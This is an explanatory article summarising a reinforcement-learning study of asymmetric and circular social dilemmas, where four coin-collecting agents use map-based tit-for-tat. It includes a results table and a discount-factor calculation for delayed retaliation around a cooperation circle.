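A weak agent may be unable to return a favour directly but able to help someone who can. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies this with four agents in separate rooms. An agent earns 2 when anyone collects a coin of its colour, and whoever collects a coin of another colour loses 1. In the circular version, A's room contains only B's coins, B's contains C's, C's contains D's, and D's contains A's. Everyone gains if all help, but no agent can directly repay the one that helped it.

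Tit-for-tat, the strategy of treating a partner as it last treated you, fails here because the partner an agent helps can never help it back. The researchers' agents instead keep a map of who can help whom and look for a circle of cooperation. They first use self-play to learn separate policies for helping different agents, then choose among these according to how the group is behaving. The table gives rewards per step, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how an agent's reward changes if it uses the strategy instead of defecting when the other three defect:

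| Strategy | Group total, two pairs | Group total, circle | Change when others defect, circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 0.64 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Tit-for-tat with a map | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Always help | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.15 |

The map-based agents cooperated almost as well as agents that always helped, without being easy to exploit. But this strategy depends heavily on knowing who is cooperating. In another set of circular games, an agent gained 0.15 per step by helping map-based partners instead of defecting, provided the researchers told those partners who could help whom and who was helping. When the partners had to work this out for themselves, the same agent lost 0.16 by helping.

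In longer circles, selfishness also takes longer to affect the agent that started it. Suppose each agent in a circle of four copies only how its own helper treated it in the previous round. If A stops helping B, then B stops helping C one round later, C stops helping D after two rounds, and D stops helping A after three. A saves 1 unit per round immediately but loses 2 per round from then on. A therefore does at least as well by continuing to help only if 2δ³ ≥ 1, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.79. In a circle of ten, it would have to be at least 0.93. Agents that can see the whole circle could respond sooner.

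The four agents in Le Gléau and colleagues' circular game were equally strong, so the results do not show how a permanently stronger agent would behave. A large buyer might treat a supplier well if the supplier's treatment of a delivery firm affected how that firm treated the buyer. But if a dictator depends on nobody, reciprocity gives it no reason to share.
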